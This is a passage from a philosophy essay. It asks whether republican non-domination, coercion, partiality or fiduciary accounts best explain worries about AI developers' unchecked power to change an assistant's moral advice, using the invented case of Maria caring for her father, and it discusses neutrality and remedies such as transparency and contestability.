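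Search engines are the closest comparison, because people also use them in private and two users may see different results. But a list of results sends Maria to pages by several authors, who may visibly disagree, whereas an assistant writes a single answer and then responds to her objections. This difference is shrinking as search engines put AI-written answers above their links.

Dependence varies more between users than between technologies. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe hardly depends on it, while someone who trusts no other source of ethical guidance depends on it heavily. Some people have long relied just as heavily on priests and doctors.

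Taken one at a time, these are differences of degree, and even the combination isn't entirely new. A large church can teach the same doctrine to priests all over the world, who give private, personal advice to people who depend on it. But if its leaders wanted to change that advice overnight, they would have to instruct thousands of priests, some of whom would object, delay or talk to a journalist. A developer needs the cooperation of only a few of its own staff to change every copy of the assistant at once. This is the closest thing here to a difference in kind, because rulers, bishops and newspaper owners have all needed many other people to carry out their wishes, and those people were a check on them even though nobody had designed them as one.

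## Does non-domination explain the worry better than coercion or bias?

Even if unused power makes people less free, that may not be what bothers them about a company that can change an assistant's moral advice overnight. Many people would object more simply that the company could force its values on Maria, or that its assistant might be biased. Both complaints are more familiar than the republican one, and neither implies that a company that behaves well has already made her less free.

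One way to compare the explanations is to change a single feature of an assistant and ask whether the worry changes too. A good explanation implies a complaint in the cases where people would still be uneasy, and none in the cases where they wouldn't. The test shows what each explanation depends on, but it can't fully settle which is better, because people who reject the republican idea of freedom may not be uneasy about the same cases.

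### When a refusal coerces

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) give the most careful treatment of the coercion account in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They ask why the people an AI affects, rather than experts on ethics, should choose its values. One possible reason is that some people would otherwise be coercing others without justification.

Steingrüber and Baum distinguish coercion from authority. Someone with authority, such as a teacher, can give people reasons to act by telling them what to do. Someone with coercive power, such as a police officer, can restrict what they are free to do. AI mostly raises the second problem. A self-driving car can stay below a certain speed without ordering its passenger to slow down. Similarly, an assistant might refuse to buy meat for its user or to write her email in gender-sensitive language. The coercer in such cases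 is whoever set the AI's moral limits, and the AI is only the means. This coercion is indirect, like that of an abusive partner who limits what someone can do with her bank account.

Whether a refusal coerces anyone depends on the background conditions. If the user can easily buy the meat herself, or through an assistant with different values, nobody has coerced her. She is like a customer whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, or a member of a bowling club with a strict dress code, who can go elsewhere. But if the assistant that refused had become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, the same refusal could coerce her. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest safeguards against AI monopolies, and especially against AI systems whose values are too similar.

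Coercion must also be unjustified to be objectionable. A company can't justify its rules just by saying that they are correct, because reasonable people disagree deeply about morality and nobody can prove who is right. Steingrüber and Baum note that anyone this uncertain about morality might also have to doubt that coercion is wrong, but they suggest that people can be surer of some moral claims than of others. They also think a company might justify its rules in another way, for example by scoring each possible rule under every serious moral theory, giving more weight to the likelier theories, and adopting the rule with the highest total. A vote among the people affected might also justify the rules, though that proposal has problems.

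A republican wouldn't be satisfied with the company's calculation. It may have produced a very good rule, but Maria would still be subject to whatever the company decided next.

The coercion account explains why monopoly makes things worse, and it doesn't imply that people have done wrong merely because they could. It will also cover more cases as people come to depend on assistants for shopping, banking and official forms. But Steingrüber and Baum's examples are all about assistants that stop users from doing what they already want to do, and Maria's assistant never refuses her anything. If it talks her out of the care home, it changes what she wants but leaves her free to act as she wishes. If we broadened "coercion" to include this, a good sermon would count as coercion too.

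### Imposing values on people who disagree

Bias fits Maria's case better. The fullest version of the partiality account comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the task is not to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any current theory captures the whole truth, since each of the main Western candidates either has implications that are very hard to accept or leaves too much undecided.

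Rawls thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to live, so even someone who found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason alone. Building the theory into AI would then impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel concludes that developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

Gabriel suggests several ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. He is cautious about how much people agree on AI in particular. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five principles, including privacy and transparency, but differed over what the principles meant. The largest share of the guidelines came from companies. Another way is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment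 in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that many people regard such a choice as fair because nobody can tilt it in their own favor. Gabriel also considers voting and public debate.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, criticize the popular proposals that AI should follow people's intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both leave too much unspecified, and neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects. They would align AI with whatever principles fair processes produce.

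Gabriel and Keeling also count the developer as one of four parties to alignment, along with the user, society and the AI itself. According to Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, they count it as a failure when an AI advances its developer's interests at the user's expense. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that manipulates a user to serve the developer's goals. Favoring the developer is a second kind of partiality, and Maria could suffer from both. If a home-care firm paid for the overnight change, the assistant would favor duty over freedom and the company over her.

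The partiality account therefore explains a good deal, including persuasion as well as refusal. It also covers unintended slants, because an assistant can be unfair by accident. Republican theorists find such slants harder to explain.

### Is this what republicans mean by domination?

Gabriel warns that trying to encode the true morality in powerful technology "could ultimately lead to forms of domination". In a passage that Steingrüber and Baum quote, Gabriel and Keeling say that aligning AI with a given moral scheme may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". If Gabriel and Keeling mean domination in the republican sense, the partiality account isn't much of a rival to the non-domination account.

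In a 2020 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, Gabriel says that when developers of powerful technologies impose values on people, this "becomes a form of domination". He thinks any scheme for aligning AI with many people must avoid domination, and that shared human rights, democratic debate and the veil of ignorance could each help.

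That sounds republican, but the veil of ignorance is a thought experiment that a company's ethicists could carry out on their own. It might lead them to good principles, but the company could drop those principles at any time and users would have no power to stop it, so a republican couldn't count it as protection. Gabriel's remarks about fundamentalists also fit the republican concept poorly. He accepts that even a pluralist scheme would have to impose values on people who reject all compromise, and that "in a sense, they are dominated". On Pettit's democratic view, whether they are dominated depends on whether they had an equal share in controlling the decision, not on whether they reject the outcome.

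Gabriel seems to use "domination" mainly for making people live under values they don't accept, whereas republicans use it for power that the people subject to it don't control. In the republican sense, a kindly master dominates his slaves even if he imposes no values on them. A government that its citizens control well doesn't dominate them, though it imposes values on somebody nearly every time it passes a law. Gabriel and Keeling's "or even" suggests they see domination as an extreme kind of imposition, but that phrase alone is weak evidence. Gabriel's democratic proposal is the closest to republicanism. He thinks a vote can give principles a legitimacy that a good argument can't, because people have actually endorsed them.

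Bashir, in *some notes on value alignment*, admires Gabriel's work but objects that it "largely brackets who controls the procedures". Bashir thinks Gabriel's approach would turn out well if the people applying the principles were fairly benign. Republicans once made the same objection to books that taught princes to be good.

### Five assistants

The accounts imply different verdicts on the five invented assistants below. The partiality verdict in the table depends only on whether the assistant itself favors some reasonable moral outlooks over others.

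| Assistant | Coercion | Partiality | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives fair answers, but its maker answers to no one | No complaint | No complaint | Complaint |
| Has a slant that its users chose and can undo | No complaint | Complaint | No complaint |
| Has a slant and comes from a tiny firm with many rivals | No complaint | Complaint | Slight complaint, or a larger one if the firm hides the slant |
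| Refuses a lawful request on moral grounds | Complaint if users can't easily go elsewhere | Complaint if reasonable people reject the grounds | Complaint if users can't easily go elsewhere and don't control the rule |
| Is sectarian because a fair vote made it so | Complaint only if people have to use it | Complaint | No complaint if the losing side still shares control |

The first assistant is Maria's, and it needs a fuller discussion than the rest.

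The second assistant might belong to a religious man who has told it to base its advice on his faith. He can switch this off whenever he likes, and the company can't override him. It seems fussy to object that his assistant is unfair to other outlooks. Gabriel doesn't have to object, because he says in the interview that an AI serving one person and affecting nobody else can follow that person's moral beliefs. But then the slant is acceptable because the user chose it, which is a matter of control, not of fairness between outlooks.

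Suppose next that five people run an assistant that openly promotes traditional family roles, and that their users could choose from dozens of others. Steingrüber and Baum would see no coercion, and most republicans would see little domination, largely because users could switch. A defender of the partiality account must either condemn the firm or say that the market as a whole should be fair, not each product in it. The second answer seems better, since a magazine with strong opinions wrongs nobody when the newsstand sells many others. But if the firm hides its slant, its users have no reason to look for a rival. Republicans can then object that the option to leave no longer protects users, while on the coercion account users still have no complaint.

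In the fourth case, Maria asks her assistant to fill in a care home's application form and it refuses, because its maker thinks children should look after their parents. The republican account fits this case less easily than the coercion account. An open refusal doesn't misrepresent anything, and it isn't clear that it removes any of Maria's options, since she can fill in the form herself. On the coercion account, what matters is how hard it would be for her to manage without the assistant. Republicans can add that it matters who controls the rule behind the refusal, but this refines the coercion complaint more than it provides a better explanation.

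In the last case, a town votes to provide a public assistant that teaches one church's view of the family. Residents who belong to another church, or to none, can clearly complain of partiality. Anyone who judges fairness by the process will find it harder to justify that complaint, because the process was fair even though the result favors one side. Gabriel could reply that human rights limit what a vote may decide, but an assistant can be very one-sided about family life without violating anyone's rights. On the coercion account, it matters whether residents need the assistant for something important, such as applying for help at home. For a republican, it matters whether the losing side can still challenge the decision and campaign to reverse it. It is hard to say whether voting can give people that kind of control.

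### The fair company that answers to no one

Suppose two assistants give Maria identical advice. One company can change its assistant whenever it likes, while the other needs approval for each change from an independent body to which users can appeal. Neither assistant refuses her anything or favors one side. Anyone who thinks Maria is in a better position with the second company will find it hard to explain why by appealing to coercion or bias, because both concern what an assistant does, and these two assistants do the same things.

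Hamilton makes a similar argument about social media. Some recent research has eased the fear that recommendation algorithms radicalize people, but Hamilton thinks users would still be unfree because the companies could influence them without answering to them. Hamilton accepts that the argument also applies to television and newspapers. Evidence that AI companies behave well, such as Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of six companies' models, likewise offers some reassurance to people who fear partiality but does not reduce the republican concern about unaccountable influence.

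This is the best evidence for the republican explanation, but it isn't decisive. Someone who prefers the second company may, like Carter, care only about the chance that the first will someday misbehave, which would be a fear of future partiality.

Lange offers another explanation of the unease, based on fiduciary law. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, uses their own judgment to look after someone else's interests and owes that person loyalty, care, good faith and candor. Lange argues that a developer takes on these duties when it designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user and to invite her reliance. Terms of service that deny this don't necessarily cancel the duties. The duties apply to a general-purpose assistant if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and trusts it with personal matters, so they probably apply to Maria's.

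A fiduciary can breach these duties without harming anyone. If a trustee invests the trust's money in a business she profits from, she breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because nobody should have to rely on the judgment of someone with that kind of conflict of interest. Lange sees the same conflict in a developer that tunes its assistant to keep users coming back or to make money from them. Maria's company could therefore have wronged her already, even if every answer was fair. Candor would also require it to warn her before making an important change.

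The fiduciary explanation is a serious rival to the republican one because it faults some well-behaved companies and identifies the fault more precisely. But under it, a company that had no conflict of interest and voluntarily kept all four duties would not be at fault. Lange says that discretion over someone's important interests isn't enough to create the duties, citing employers, who have it without being fiduciaries. Pettit, by contrast, counts some employers as dominators. Republicans would ask who could make the developer keep its duties. If a court could, fiduciary law would itself be one of the checks they want.

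### What non-domination misses

People can have full and equal control over an AI and still get bad advice from it. In the interview, Gabriel recalls the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world decided online whom a self-driving car should hit. As he remembers it, people in many places thought rich people's lives mattered more than poor people's. Suppose such people had full and equal control over Maria's assistant, and it told her not to give up much for her father because he had never earned much. Nobody might be dominating her, but something would be badly wrong, and most people who worry about what AI will teach would worry about this.

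Republicans can rightly reply that a theory of freedom isn't meant to cover everything, but then their theory can't be the whole explanation. The partiality account doesn't do much better here, because it protects *reasonable* outlooks from one another, and contempt for the poor is hardly reasonable. The simplest complaint about the advice is that it's wrong.

Non-domination also has trouble with influence that is too weak to count as power. Suppose a small app gives Maria one misleading answer about care homes because its owner dislikes them. She half believes it for a week and never opens the app again. She has a right to be annoyed, but saying the owner had power over her would be an exaggeration. Lovett and Pettit might say the owner dominated her briefly and very slightly. That gets the emphasis wrong, because the owner deceived her, and the deception would have been just as wrong if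 he could never have repeated it.

If assistants in everyday use turn out to affect moral views as little as Kalla's stealth chatbot affected political ones, their developers have little power of this kind. But anyone an assistant did mislead would still have a complaint.

### Do the accounts have to compete?

A natural response is to keep all of these complaints and treat non-domination as supplementing the coercion and partiality accounts. A user's options, what the assistant tells her, and who can change it may vary independently, so one complaint is unlikely to cover everything.

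Non-domination would add a reason to care about how a company stays fair. Someone who wants only fair principles could let the company be the sole judge of whether it was following them. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, want researchers to focus less on how people can take part in training AI and more on how to hold AI accountable to the people subject to its decisions. They compare AI with public health officials and car designers, who make controversial decisions that other people usually have good reason to accept. These decision-makers are overseen by democratic institutions, directly or through regulation, and can give reasons that others can challenge. A republican would want similar oversight and reasons for Maria, which fair principles alone wouldn't provide.

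Gabriel and Keeling could answer that a fair process should also govern later changes to the principles, including who may make them. That seems right and would make the partiality account much stronger, but it would do so by adding control over the developer, which is most of what republicans want.

Non-domination therefore explains one part of the worry better than coercion or partiality does, the part that would remain after a company had behaved well for years. It is worse than partiality at explaining the fear that AI will teach people one-sided morals, and no better than coercion at explaining anger about refusals. It is the best of the three explanations for someone who is troubled that a few companies get to decide such things at all. But it doesn't explain the worry of someone who would be content once she knew that the answers were balanced, and a republican would have to persuade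 her that she ought to worry about something else.

Keeping all three complaints also creates a problem, because their remedies can conflict. A country with fifty openly sectarian assistants that users could easily leave would do well by the coercion account and fairly well by the republican one, but every assistant would be biased. Replacing them all with one scrupulously balanced assistant would remove the bias but make everyone dependent on a single company.

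## Does non-domination require AI to be neutral on moral questions?

People who worry about bias usually want a neutral assistant, whereas republicans want someone to be able to stop the developer. The republican demand might still include neutrality, because if a company's power over Maria is already objectionable, using it to promote a view of family duty seems worse. Political theorists have had a version of this argument about governments, and it is the best place to start.

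### What a republican state may promote

Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, call a principle perfectionist if it requires governments to design policies with the aim of encouraging or discouraging particular views of the good life and the plans people base on them. A law on humane slaughter may raise the price of kosher meat and make a Jewish way of life slightly harder, but it isn't perfectionist if legislators only wanted to protect animals. Every policy has side effects like this on somebody, so neutrality can only sensibly be about aims. Even free speech helps some creeds win converts while others die out.

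Perfectionism has three versions of differing strength, and neutrality has two. Strong neutrality forbids the state from ever trying to encourage or discourage a way of life. Moderate neutrality forbids it only from promoting one view of the good without leaving people a reasonable range of choice.

| | What the state should do | Fits strong neutrality? | Fits moderate neutrality? |
|---|---|---|---|
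| Strong perfectionism | Encourage the one correct way of life and discourage all others | No | No |
| Moderate perfectionism | Encourage the best way of life, discourage bad ones, leave the merely acceptable ones alone | No | No |
| Weak perfectionism | Discourage bad ways of life and favor none of the others | No | Yes |

The "no" for moderate perfectionism and moderate neutrality is debatable, since a state could encourage one way of life and still leave people many others. The "yes" is easier to accept, because plenty of people who want a neutral state would still like it to discourage fascism.

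Republicans have to accept at least one weak perfectionist principle, because wanting to minimize domination gives them a reason to discourage any way of life that involves dominating other people. Lovett and Whitfield ask whether republicans can stop there, and consider two doctrines that put minimizing domination first. Both also encourage a life of active citizenship. The stronger one discourages every other way of life, while the milder one discourages only those that involve dominating others.

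The commitment to non-domination itself rules out strong perfectionism. A state that tried to suppress every way of life but one would need such intrusive powers that it would probably create more domination than it removed. It would also make outcasts of people unsuited to the favored life, whom employers or neighbors could then dominate. But a state can encourage people to take part in politics without doing either of these things, so non-domination does not rule out moderate perfectionism.

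Rawls also argued against perfectionism on the grounds that lasting disagreement among reasonable people gives everyone reason to doubt their own judgments about the good life. Lovett and Whitfield think republicans can't borrow this argument, because their own case for non-domination depends on a judgment about the good life, that people can't flourish while someone dominates them. Republicans must therefore either accept some moderate perfectionism or give up that case.

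This does not follow, because someone can be sure that domination is bad for people without knowing which life is best, just as a doctor can know that smoking is harmful without knowing the ideal diet. Lovett and Whitfield themselves point out that stronger perfectionist principles need finer judgments about the good. A republican could judge that domination is bad, decline to make those finer judgments, and be committed only to weak perfectionism. But Rawls's doubt would still apply if reasonable people also disagreed about whether domination is bad.

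Lovett and Whitfield (2016) suggest that some people can't live by their own convictions without being dominated. Moen (2023) writes in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that their article mentions women whose convictions require them to be subordinate to a husband who answers to nobody. Lovett and Whitfield conclude that republicans can't justify their policies to everyone who is willing to cooperate on fair terms.

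The 2016 article also goes further than the draft, arguing that republicans can't be neutral at all, rather than just that they must accept the possibility of some perfectionism. Moen (2023), in *Republicanism as critique of liberalism*, lists measures that Lovett and Whitfield now think republicans should support, including compulsory voting, subsidies for candidates, and an education in "a patriotic love of republican institutions". Lovett and Whitfield replace neutrality with a principle of toleration, which lets the state encourage some worthwhile ways of life but not put any worthwhile one at a special disadvantage. In practice this is close to the milder doctrine of 2013.

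Republicans also disagree about why a state should encourage active citizenship. In 2004, Paul Weithman distinguished political republicans, who value civic virtue because it protects people's freedom, from perfectionist republicans, who think it is part of a good life. He argued that only the perfectionist reason could justify measures to promote it. *Perfectionist Republicanism*, a 2024 Cambridge dissertation, accepts that conclusion and argues that the republic should also cultivate excellence in the arts, science and athletics. But Moen is right that the instrumental reason, protecting freedom, is enough. Someone who never votes or protests may live very well and still take advantage of neighbors who do. A policy justified this way still isn't neutral, because the state aims to encourage a way of life. But it is easier to defend to people who would rather spend their time on other things,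 and it promotes only as much civic virtue as freedom needs.

### Moen's dilemma for Pettit

Pettit wants the state to be more or less neutral. He thinks people want non-domination whatever else they want. He also thinks the state should serve only interests that citizens can admit to in public without embarrassment, because those interests are compatible with treating everyone as free and equal. Citizens keep what he calls virtual control of their government as long as they are ready to protest when "the red lights go on", so they don't need to be activists.

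Moen argues that Pettit can have this neutrality only if his theory recommends much the same institutions as Carter and Kramer's view that only prevention makes people unfree. Pettit objects that, on their view, people can free themselves by flattering the powerful. Moen answers with Kramer's example of a bully, Barry, who lets Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest grovels. Ernest was always free to grovel and then eat the apple, so groveling gains him no new freedom. But Barry has taken away every combination of actions in which Ernest eats the apple without groveling. So even people who care only about prevention have a reason to want reliably enforced rights, which would also let Ernest look Barry in the eye.

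Moen thinks republicans would have to demand stronger protection than the eyeball test requires in order to recommend different institutions. That protection would require citizens who look for abuses of power instead of waiting to hear about them, and a state that tried to produce such citizens would no longer be neutral. So Pettit cannot both remain neutral and recommend something distinctive. In *Eliminating Terms of Confusion*, Moen makes a similar point about Rawls and concludes that Rawls and Pettit defend the same institutions on the same grounds.

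Pettit has two objections to the more demanding kind of citizenship. Officials who feel trusted tend to behave better, and a state that forces people to be more virtuous than they want to be will cause more domination than it prevents. Moen replies that trust makes abuse less likely but leaves officials with the same power, so republicans in particular should not rely on it. Moen also argues that the state could use nudges and civic education instead of force.

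Pettit's best reply is to stay neutral and deny that this makes his theory redundant. Stronger protection can come from inspectors, not only from more vigilant citizens as Moen assumes. In the earlier example, a scrupulous company that nobody checks has a 2% chance of slanting its model in any year. If that estimate is sound, someone who cares only about prevention has little reason to pay for an inspection. A republican has a good reason to pay for one, and a law requiring inspections doesn't rank anyone's way of life. Moen could answer that someone has to watch the inspectors. That is true, and Pettit agrees that institutions fail if citizens won't defend them, but this only requires citizens who will protest occasionally.

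Virtual control depends on red lights, which is a weakness when it comes to AI, because a subtle slant like the overnight change to Maria's assistant wouldn't set any off. Either users have to hunt for slants themselves, which is the demanding citizenship Pettit wants to avoid, or someone has to set up warnings for them. Warnings seem much better, since they would let Maria get on with looking after her father.

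### From states to companies

The usual argument for a neutral state applies only partly to a company. States coerce people, tax them to fund that coercion, and are hard to leave. None of this is true of a company that sells an opinionated assistant, so at first sight the company has as much right to its opinions as a magazine does.

But a republican can't simply give companies the permission that Lovett and Whitfield give to states. If citizens really control their government, then it is acting on their instructions when it encourages civic virtue, just as Bob is acting on Andrea's when he refuses to hand over the keys to her alcohol cupboard. A developer that encouraged the same virtue would be acting on its own.

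The side-constraints also work differently for developers. A government that wants everyone to live in one way has to acquire new powers first, and republicans can object to those powers. A developer can already adjust its assistant's moral advice, and doing so doesn't increase its power. Republicans object to that power whether or not the developer uses it to promote a way of life, so this side-constraint is less useful against such promotion by a developer than by a government. The worry about outcasts applies better to developers, since popular assistants that all criticized care homes could turn a daughter's relatives against her for using one.

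Maria's assistant is neutral now, but the company can change it tomorrow, so neutrality isn't sufficient for non-domination. If an outside body enforced neutrality, she would be much safer, but because of the enforcement rather than the neutrality. Suppose the same body instead enforced a published rule that the assistant must always argue for family duty and must admit that it is doing so. On Lovett's procedural view, the company would lose about as much of its discretion over her as it would under a neutrality rule. Maria might complain that she had no share in controlling the rule, but she could say the same of a neutrality rule.

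Neutrality is also awkward to rely on because it is about aims. A company that promises to be neutral is making a promise about what it will try to do, and republicans don't want Maria to depend on the company's intentions.

Neutrality isn't necessary either, as in the case of the religious man whose assistant follows his faith. Maria could similarly pick an adviser written by a carers' association that believes daughters like her give up too much. A republican would have little objection, as long as nobody could change the adviser without her agreement and she could return to the balanced version whenever she liked.

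Maria's control matters more here than her choice. A servant who picks his own master still has a master, and if the association could rewrite the adviser on a whim, Maria would only have exchanged one master for another. Many products that let users choose a "personality" or a set of values would not give them this control, because the company can still change how the chosen option behaves.

After a year of hearing that she does too much, Maria may no longer want to switch back. Republican theory can't easily describe this, or other slow changes in her values, as a loss of freedom. But if the prospect bothers her, she can bind herself in advance, as Andrea did, for example by telling the adviser to argue the opposite case every few months.

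### Neutrality as a stopgap

Hardly any users have that much control yet, and outside checks on developers are weak, so neutrality might still be the best rule in the meantime. Someone can think that a good government would be right to promote good lives and still want to forbid all governments from trying, because bad ones would abuse the permission. Clarke (2012) calls this precautionary neutrality "prophylactic" in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*.

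Neutrality is a sensible precaution for developers because it leaves them less to decide than a promise to promote only sound moral views, which would let them choose which views are sound. It is also much easier for outsiders to check than a promise to be wise. Catholics, Confucians and secular feminists all have a motive to report a slant against their own outlook, and each can ask the same question from both sides and compare the answers.

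Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* treats neutrality as a serious constraint that other considerations sometimes outweigh. That is sensible for a state whose voters and courts can judge the exceptions. But neutrality barely constrains a company that can decide, unchecked, when to depart from it. So while checks are weak, republicans should want a stricter rule than Patten's, with a few exceptions that the company publishes in advance.

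The obvious republican objection is that a company that imposes neutrality on itself is still a master, though a restrained one. French Protestants were in a similar position in the seventeenth century. Henry IV had granted them toleration in the Edict of Nantes of 1598, and had also let them garrison fortified towns. Louis XIII took away the garrisons in 1629 but left the toleration in place, and Louis XIV revoked that too in 1685. On a republican view, the Protestants had already lost their security in 1629, because from then on they worshipped only by the king's permission.

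The objection is correct, but it doesn't make neutrality pointless. Those years of toleration were uneven but far better than what followed, and republicans have reason to value non-interference as well as non-domination. The more serious danger is that users who get balanced answers have little reason to demand inspectors, and a company might offer neutrality so that nobody asks for more.

A neutrality rule also leaves the company some discretion, because the company has to decide which views the assistant should be neutral between. Most developers would include the view that children should make sacrifices for their parents and exclude the view that daughters should obey their fathers in everything. Many views fall between these two, and users have no say in where the company draws the line.

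Republicans should probably support neutral defaults for now on questions like Maria's, where reasonable people disagree. But they should not treat these defaults as a substitute for outside checks. If good checks are put in place, supporters of neutrality will need a reason other than freedom.

### Sides that republicans might want assistants to take

Maria's father also depends on someone else's goodwill. He can no longer manage alone, so Maria has a good deal of power over him, and the assistant works for her. Suppose she wants to get him to sign the care home's form by telling him he is only going for a fortnight, and she asks the assistant for help. An assistant that did whatever its user wanted would help her deceive him. A republican should want the assistant to take her father's side, at least by telling her that he ought to know what he is signing.

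This is weak perfectionism on a small scale, and moderate neutrality permits it. Pettit's idea of interests that people can admit to in public gives a rough test for such cases. Maria could tell anyone that she needs a rest, but she would be embarrassed to say that she wants to trick her father. The case also gives republicans a reason to be less enthusiastic about user control, since Maria's control over the assistant protects her from the company but doesn't protect her father.

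Servility is a harder subject. A few users in Sharma and colleagues' study trusted only Claude's moral guidance. Republicans would presumably want an assistant to encourage such people to talk to friends and form their own views. An assistant can't curb its developer's power, but it can make its users a little less dependent. This encouragement takes a side, but it is perhaps the side republicans have the best reason to want an assistant to take. The developer may lose business by it, however, and could reverse it at any time.

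But suppose a woman asks the assistant how to be a more obedient wife, because her faith requires it. Under Lovett and Whitfield's principle of toleration, a state may encourage independence as long as it doesn't put her way of life at a special disadvantage. A state can do this by subsidizing candidates for office and otherwise leaving her alone. An assistant has only the one conversation, and if it praises independence there, it is also criticizing obedience, so the distinction between encouraging one way of life and discouraging another nearly disappears.

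The best the assistant can do may be to answer her question, make sure she knows where she could turn if she wanted to leave, and not press the matter. This protects her ability to leave without telling her that she lives badly. Some republicans would think this response too weak, because her husband dominates her whether or not she minds.

An assistant could also promote civic independence. It might encourage Maria to vote, to attend council meetings about care funding, and to complain when a developer changes its model without notice. Moen describes a "comprehensive republicanism" whose citizens raise the alarm themselves rather than wait for a warning. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could do a lot to produce such citizens.

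Republicans should be wary of this offer, even though they would like the result. A government under popular control might nudge its citizens toward vigilance because they had asked it to. A developer that did this quietly would be exercising the kind of unchecked power over people's values that it was teaching them to distrust. Even if the lesson were good, users would still depend on the company to keep teaching it. An assistant that openly encouraged vigilance, and let Maria switch that encouragement off, would be much less objectionable.

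Maria shouldn't be able to switch off the assistant's concern for her father, since he is the one it protects. But the developer can justify that concern without inventing a moral outlook. Many countries already have laws about when a relative may decide for someone who can no longer decide for himself, and what the relative must do to find out his wishes. If the assistant followed those laws, it would protect him under public rules that neither Maria nor the company could rewrite.

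## What would transparency, contestability and user control have to achieve?

Laws about deciding for a relative protect Maria's father because neither she nor the company can rewrite them. Maria has much less protection of that kind against the company. People who worry about developers' power usually want companies to publish their rules, listen to complaints or give users more settings. Each could help her, but a company that did all three could still change its advice to her overnight.

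### Pettit's conditions

Republicans worked out what a good check on power requires by thinking about governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism points out that no system of laws can cover every case, so judges and officials will always need some discretion. Legislators have even more, since they can change the laws, and laws that changed every day would be no better than none. Most republicans therefore want citizens to have an effective opportunity to contest what the authorities decide, rather than requiring every decision to express the will of the people. Pettit sets three conditions for that opportunity.

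The authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and the public must be able to debate those reasons openly. An agency can't just announce its experts' conclusions. Every person and group must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial forum, rather like a court of appeal, must hear the objections.

If these conditions applied to the company behind Maria's assistant, it would have to explain why the assistant now begins with what parents give up for their children, and "our ethics team thought it best" wouldn't be enough. Maria could object without paying for a subscription or hiring a lawyer. So could her father, who has never used the assistant but may be affected by the change. Whoever heard their objections would have no stake in the decision and could make the company restore the old answers.

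Unlike a government, a company doesn't have to hold elections or run a court. A public body could hear the objections instead, provided the company had to obey its decisions. An appeals panel of company employees wouldn't be impartial. An outside panel might be, but if it could only make recommendations, the company would still make the final decision.

Republican theorists want an external check that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. We can test whether a remedy provides one by asking what it would prevent if someone bought the company to promote family duty. A promise by the old owners wouldn't stop the new owner, but a court order still would.

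A remedy can give users four things. *Sight* is being able to find out what the company does with its power. *Voice* is being able to object and get an answer. *Exit* is being able to leave without losing too much, and *control* is being able to have a decision changed or stopped even if the company would rather keep it. Contestability requires sight, voice and control together, because one can't make up for the lack of another. Suppose outsiders notice 90% of slants, a forum takes up half of those, and the company reverses 20% of the slants the forum takes up. The company then reverses 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 of all slants, or 9%. Perfect detection would raise that only to 10%. If the forum could give orders, and the company therefore reversed 90% of the slants it took up, the figure would be about 40%.

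### Published rules and even-handedness tests

Transparency has to let someone outside the company discover a change in time to object to it. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are a start. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized it around five values so that models can use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that did this would be a good adviser for Maria.

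Publication makes outside criticism possible. Within a week, the blogger Mowshowitz had compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Maria's case is difficult, and she could read all five values and still not know whether her assistant will begin with her father's loneliness or her own exhaustion.

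What a company publishes can also differ from what its models do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully meet the new version of the Model Spec and is exploring new ways to train them. Someone who reads the Model Spec therefore learns how OpenAI wants its models to behave, rather than how ChatGPT currently behaves.

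Companies also give some notice of changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced in August 2026 that the company had updated the Model Spec. The note mentioned clearer guidance on teenagers and on false premises, and "a few other small changes and copy edits". Anyone could identify the small changes by comparing the two texts. Outsiders could not make that comparison if a company changed its training data or an unpublished system prompt, which is how it would be most likely to alter Maria's advice. OpenAI also announced the update only after making it, so users could not object beforehand.

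A useful duty to give notice would therefore apply to the assistant's behavior as well as to the published text. It couldn't cover every update, because users would soon stop reading the notices. It might cover any measurable shift in what an assistant recommends or emphasizes on questions where reasonable people disagree. Measuring the shift matters because some slants are accidental, and a company can't give notice of a slant it doesn't know about.

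Even complete openness wouldn't force the company to keep its promises. In 1814 Louis XVIII gave France a written charter that promised freedom of the press, and presented it as a gift from the crown. In July 1830 his successor, Charles X, suspended that freedom by decree, citing an article of the same charter that let the king issue decrees for the safety of the state. Within days, crowds shouting "Long live the Charter!" drove him from power. The published charter hadn't stopped him, but it helped the crowds act together, because people in Paris knew what the crown had promised and knew that others knew it too. Published rules could help an assistant's critics in the same way, but the critics would still need some power of their own.

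Publishing a promise gives it a little legal force. American regulators have long treated a company that breaks its privacy policy as deceiving its customers, and they might treat a company that breaks a published promise of balance the same way. The company could avoid that charge by changing the promise before it changed the assistant.

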